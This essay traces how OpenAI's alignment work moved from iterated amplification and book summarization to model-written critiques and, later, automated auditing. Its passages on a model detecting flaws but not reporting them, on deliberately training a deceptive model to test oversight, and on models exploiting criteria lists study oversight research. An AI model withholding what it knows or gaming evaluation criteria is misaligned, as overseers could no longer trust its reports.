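Christiano stopped expecting iterated amplification to work in its original form well before the book paper appeared, so his change of mind is unlikely to explain why OpenAI dropped the project. In a discussion from around the time he left OpenAI, he recalled that until mid-2017 he had thought the method might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he believed it needed more fundamental additions. He still took part in the puzzle experiments, published that October, and in the book paper, published almost three years later.

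His main worry concerned tasks where a model has to learn from a large amount of data, such as translation. A tree of questions could in principle do the learning, with two branches each drawing conclusions from half of the data. The final answer would then depend on intermediate results, such as statistics about each half. These may be too large for the trained model to memorize, and working them out again for every question may take too much computation. The model would then have no way to justify its answers. The project could not test this worry, because a few hundred short summaries support the final summary of a book and the program stores them all.

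Christiano also denied that he was returning to theory because he now thought the algorithms weren't ready for experiments. He said he had probably always been able to describe some way iterated amplification might fail.

### A new team leader

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, almost eight months before the book paper came out. In *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021), he described a new nonprofit where he would concentrate on theory and was the only researcher for the time being. He had expected to return to theory eventually, and said he would probably have done so earlier if Geoffrey Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team. He later told TIME that theory was his natural strength. He had spent four years on experiments largely because experimental alignment research was not well developed and he could help start it at OpenAI. He did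 not mention the results with books in any of these accounts.

Other people left OpenAI at about the same time. They included Amodei, who had written the 2018 paper with Christiano and Shlegeris, and ten others named in comments on the forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. According to one of the comments, Leike had joined OpenAI and would lead its alignment team. He came from DeepMind, where he had worked for four years on learning from human feedback and recursive reward modeling.

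Leadership of the team passed from the main author of iterated amplification to the main author of recursive reward modeling while the book project was still under way. This probably influenced the team's later research, since they looked for better ways to help evaluators rather than better ways to split tasks. But both men had managed the book project, so the change of leader does not look like a break with the earlier work.

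Five of the book paper's seven authors also worked on a competing project, InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. OpenAI reported in its 2022 description of its alignment research that people preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model 100 times larger. Fine-tuning had taken less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training, and about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Customers' requests also gave the researchers varied tasks that people were willing to pay for.

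After a large labeling effort, the book model's summaries were still far worse than those written by people. Summarizing books and following instructions are too different to compare directly, but a small team choosing between the two projects had good reason to favor InstructGPT. No one involved seems to have said that OpenAI stopped the book work for this reason.

### Critiques written by a model

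The team's next experiment on helping labelers appeared in June 2022, nine months after the book paper. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. Wu, Ouyang and Leike co-wrote both papers, and 17 of the 19 labelers named in the later one had also worked on the books.

The texts were now short stories, encyclopedia articles and web pages, mostly under 2,048 tokens. Labelers wrote over 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 passages, and each question asked for a summary of one aspect of the text. For example, one question asked for the setting of a story about a quiet king, and the first answer was a medieval kingdom. After a critique that the answer should mention that the setting was a video game, a revised answer named the game, *Minecraft*.

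The researchers trained a single model to answer the question, predict whether an answer had a flaw, write a critique, predict whether a critique was helpful, and revise an answer. They collected the training examples in rounds, because labelers could only criticize the model's answers once it could write some. The model learned entirely by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

To find out whether the critiques helped people, Saunders and colleagues gave labelers a question, an answer and a passage of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, and asked them to list as many flaws in the answer as they could. Some labelers worked alone. Others also received eight critiques from the model, ranked by how helpful the model predicted they would be, and could adopt or edit them. The model wrote some of the answers. Labelers wrote the rest, some honestly and some with a deliberate flaw that was hard to notice.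 Six labelers worked on each question, one for each combination of answer type and help, and none had seen the passage before.

With the model's help, labelers found about 50% more flaws and took about as long to find each one. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model answers, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
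| Misleading answers in which labelers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Critiques that the author of the misleading answer considered valid | 73% | 71% |

The ratings alone would be weak evidence, since labelers who see eight complaints about an answer may think less of it even if the complaints are wrong. The misleading answers provide better evidence because the people who wrote them knew which flaw they had planted. These writers considered almost the same share of critiques valid whether or not the model had helped the labelers, so the labelers seem to have found more real flaws rather than accepted more bad criticism. Most of the additional flaws were minor, usually something missing from the answer, but labelers also found more serious ones. Even with help, they missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

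This experiment had a control group, which the book project lacked, so it could test whether a model's help improved people's judgments. But Saunders and colleagues did not use the improved judgments to train a model to write better answers. They had first asked labelers to compare two answers, the kind of judgment a reward model learns from, but found that task harder to work with. Each project carried out part of the loop, and neither showed that better-informed judgments lead to a better model.

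The experiment was also closer to what Christiano had wanted for alignment research, because the model could read the entire passage at once. But labelers took only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, so they needed less help than they would with a novel.

### Flaws a model detects but does not report

A model that helps people judge its own answers is useful only if it reports the flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models do this by comparing two ways of choosing between answers. In one, the model acts as a discriminator and predicts which of two answers is more likely to have a flaw. In the other, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is chosen. If the discriminator chooses better, it is using information that the critiques did not give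 the person.

One measure of success is how often people prefer the chosen answer to a randomly selected one of the same two. When both are the same answer, this counts as half a win. If a method chooses the better answer with probability p, its score is

¼ + p/2.

Guessing scores 50% and perfect choices score 75%. Suppose the discriminator is right 70% of the time and the method based on critiques 60% of the time. They would score 60% and 55%, a gap of 5 percentage points.

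On the summaries, the discriminator did better than the critiques, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Larger models were better at both writing critiques and detecting flaws. On tasks with known answers, the discriminator did better on a logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading comprehension questions.

The gap on summaries could exist even if the model reports every specific flaw it detects. A discriminator might mark down an answer because it recognizes the style of a labeler who often makes mistakes, without finding a flaw in the answer itself. The critique-based method has a different advantage, because a person checks each critique and the model can benefit from a lucky guess. The labelers' judgments, which serve as the standard for the summaries, also contain mistakes.

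Christiano's new work also addressed the problem behind this measurement. In 2021, he, Cotra and Mark Xu published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to tell people what it knows even when they cannot check its answers. Leike wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that a model might predict how a new drug affects the body without being able to explain its prediction. Even with a similarly capable assistant, people would not be able to tell whether the drug was safe, and a trial might miss side effects that take years to appear.

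Leike thought the gap between detecting and reporting flaws was probably the closest available measure of this problem. He found the gap surprisingly small in the critique experiment, and his team had since struggled to produce a clear example of the problem in simple tasks or in programming tasks designed for the purpose. But he was worried that the gap did not shrink with larger models. Christiano and Leike, who had both managed the book project, were now working on the same problem, Christiano through theory and Leike through measurements on existing models.

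### Why critiques are simpler than a tree

In a 2023 interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike called a critique model "the simplest assistant model". To build one, researchers need examples of answers and their flaws, but not a program that divides the task or training phases that start with the smallest pieces. The same approach works for summaries, essays and code, whereas a method for dividing novels doesn't help much with code.

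Mistakes also do less damage than in the book tree, where labelers had to treat the lower-level summaries as correct. A false critique wastes some of the labeler's time, but the labeler can reject it after looking at the passage. The helper can therefore be useful even if many of its suggestions are wrong. It also writes critiques directly from the text and the answer, which largely avoids auto-induced distributional shift.

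Leike based his strategy on the principle that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. One of his examples is peer review at a machine learning conference. He estimated that writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours. Four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. If the relative ease of evaluation gives a person with an assistant an advantage over an equally capable model, the person can supervise work that neither could easily produce alone. Leike said that most people understand iterated amplification as the version based on imitation, which does not use this advantage.

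The principle has exceptions that matter for safety, such as code that has a well-hidden flaw and that evaluators cannot safely run. Saunders and colleagues add that some questions don't lead to easier ones. For example, evaluating a climate change plan may require answering economic questions, which in turn depend on climate predictions.

Filan raised another difficulty, similar to Christiano's worry about manipulated judgments. If people reward critiques that only sound convincing, each new helper could make them better at recognizing flaws that sound convincing instead of real ones. Leike agreed that this was one of the main questions about scalable oversight. He proposed deliberately training a deceptive model and testing whether the method caught it.

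Critiques also leave the book project's original problem unsolved. If a critique says that a summary of a novel leaves out the hero's brother, a labeler who has not read the novel still has to find out whether the brother matters. A quotation or a set of chapter summaries could help, so critiques and chapter summaries could be used together. Saunders and colleagues listed answering questions about whole books among the harder tasks for future critique research. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of their results, presents the chapter summaries as an earlier example of the same kind of help.

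### From critics to automated evaluators

OpenAI later applied critiques to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), where a model helps people find errors in programs written by language models. Code suits this approach because people often overlook bugs but can confirm one when somebody points it out. In preliminary experiments that Leike described to Filan, however, people who could not program did not know which questions to ask when they tried to find problems in code with a model's help. Iterated amplification could face the same problem, because it depends on a person choosing useful subquestions.

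By then OpenAI had made such work part of a larger plan. In 2023 it created the Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. In the announcement, which 80,000 Hours quotes, OpenAI set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as people, and to use it to work out how to align more capable systems.

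This plan made a perfect oversight method less urgent. In 2022 OpenAI had already written that no known solution to alignment would scale indefinitely, and that it would aim for a system good enough to speed up the research. Leike told Filan that such a system would not have to compete with commercial products, so his team could accept some loss of ability if training on small, separate tasks made the system easier to trust. In principle, this favored returning to decomposition, because worse results than end-to-end training would matter less. But OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in 2024, before it could carry out the four-year plan, and Leike moved to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

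At Anthropic, models now do much of the evaluation. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike describes automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into harmful behavior and a third judges the resulting conversation. The tested model might, for example, act as a shopping assistant on an illegal market. Leike considers this the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one, and Anthropic uses it to decide which problems to work on. People can still read and understand these conversations, but Claude, Anthropic's own model, already does most of the reading.

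The harder problem, overseeing difficult tasks without clear criteria, remains unsolved. Leike reports that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on it and made little progress. His best guess is that the tasks for which the team has human labels don't benefit from careful reasoning, so its methods have nothing to improve. He hopes to avoid the problem for some tasks. For example, researchers could write a list of criteria, train a model to meet them, and revise the list when the model finds a way to exploit it. But the list is again a proxy for what people actually want, which the book project tried to train on directly.

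Christiano has since returned to OpenAI in a different role. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he was joining the boards of the company and of its nonprofit, including the nonprofit board's safety and security committee. This gives him a part in governing OpenAI's safety practices, but it is not evidence that the company has resumed work on iterated amplification.

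### Failure, longer context windows or a new name

One explanation is that the method failed. Training on the full tree was expensive and brought no measurable improvement, which must have made another round less attractive. The forum post *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* points to a wider loss of confidence. It claims that Ought became largely inactive because its attempts at factored cognition had failed, and that this made many people pessimistic about splitting up tasks. The post offers no evidence for this and received no replies. OpenAI's researchers never described the project as a failure. The company called it the first large-scale experiment on scaling alignment techniques, and in August 2022 it still listed iterated amplification among the methods it wanted to use.

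The team turned to critiques before models could read a whole novel at once. Its critique experiments of 2022 used passages of at most 3,840 tokens, far shorter than a novel. Longer context windows therefore cannot explain the change of direction, though they can explain why nobody at OpenAI had much reason to return to the tree later, since a model that can read a whole novel no longer needs a tree to summarize it.

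The success of simpler methods better explains why OpenAI did not continue the work. Within a year of the book paper, InstructGPT had shown how much ordinary human feedback could improve models that customers were already using, and critiques had measurably helped labelers without a tree of subtasks. Leike wrote that the critique results had made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling, because helping people evaluate had turned out to be easier than he expected. He also considered that it might have been easier because the labelers were not very careful without help.

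OpenAI also kept pursuing the work's purpose under another name, recursive reward modeling. Leike's team, with many of the same researchers and labelers, kept looking for ways to use models to help people judge other models. The procedure changed much more than the purpose did in these later projects.

| | Book summaries (2021) | Critiques (2022) | Automated auditing (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the helper provides | Summaries of smaller parts | A list of possible flaws | Conversations that test another model |
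| Who judges the result | Labelers | Labelers | Another model |
| What the judge can check | The direct input, which is the book's text only at the lowest level | The whole passage | The whole conversation |
| What the judgments are for | Training the next summarization model | Measuring whether critiques help | Guiding changes to training |

Help with evaluation was the only main part of the book project that clearly continued in later projects. Those projects did not build on the book project's tree of tasks, and OpenAI did not later add the learned questions or the distillation that the original work had left out.
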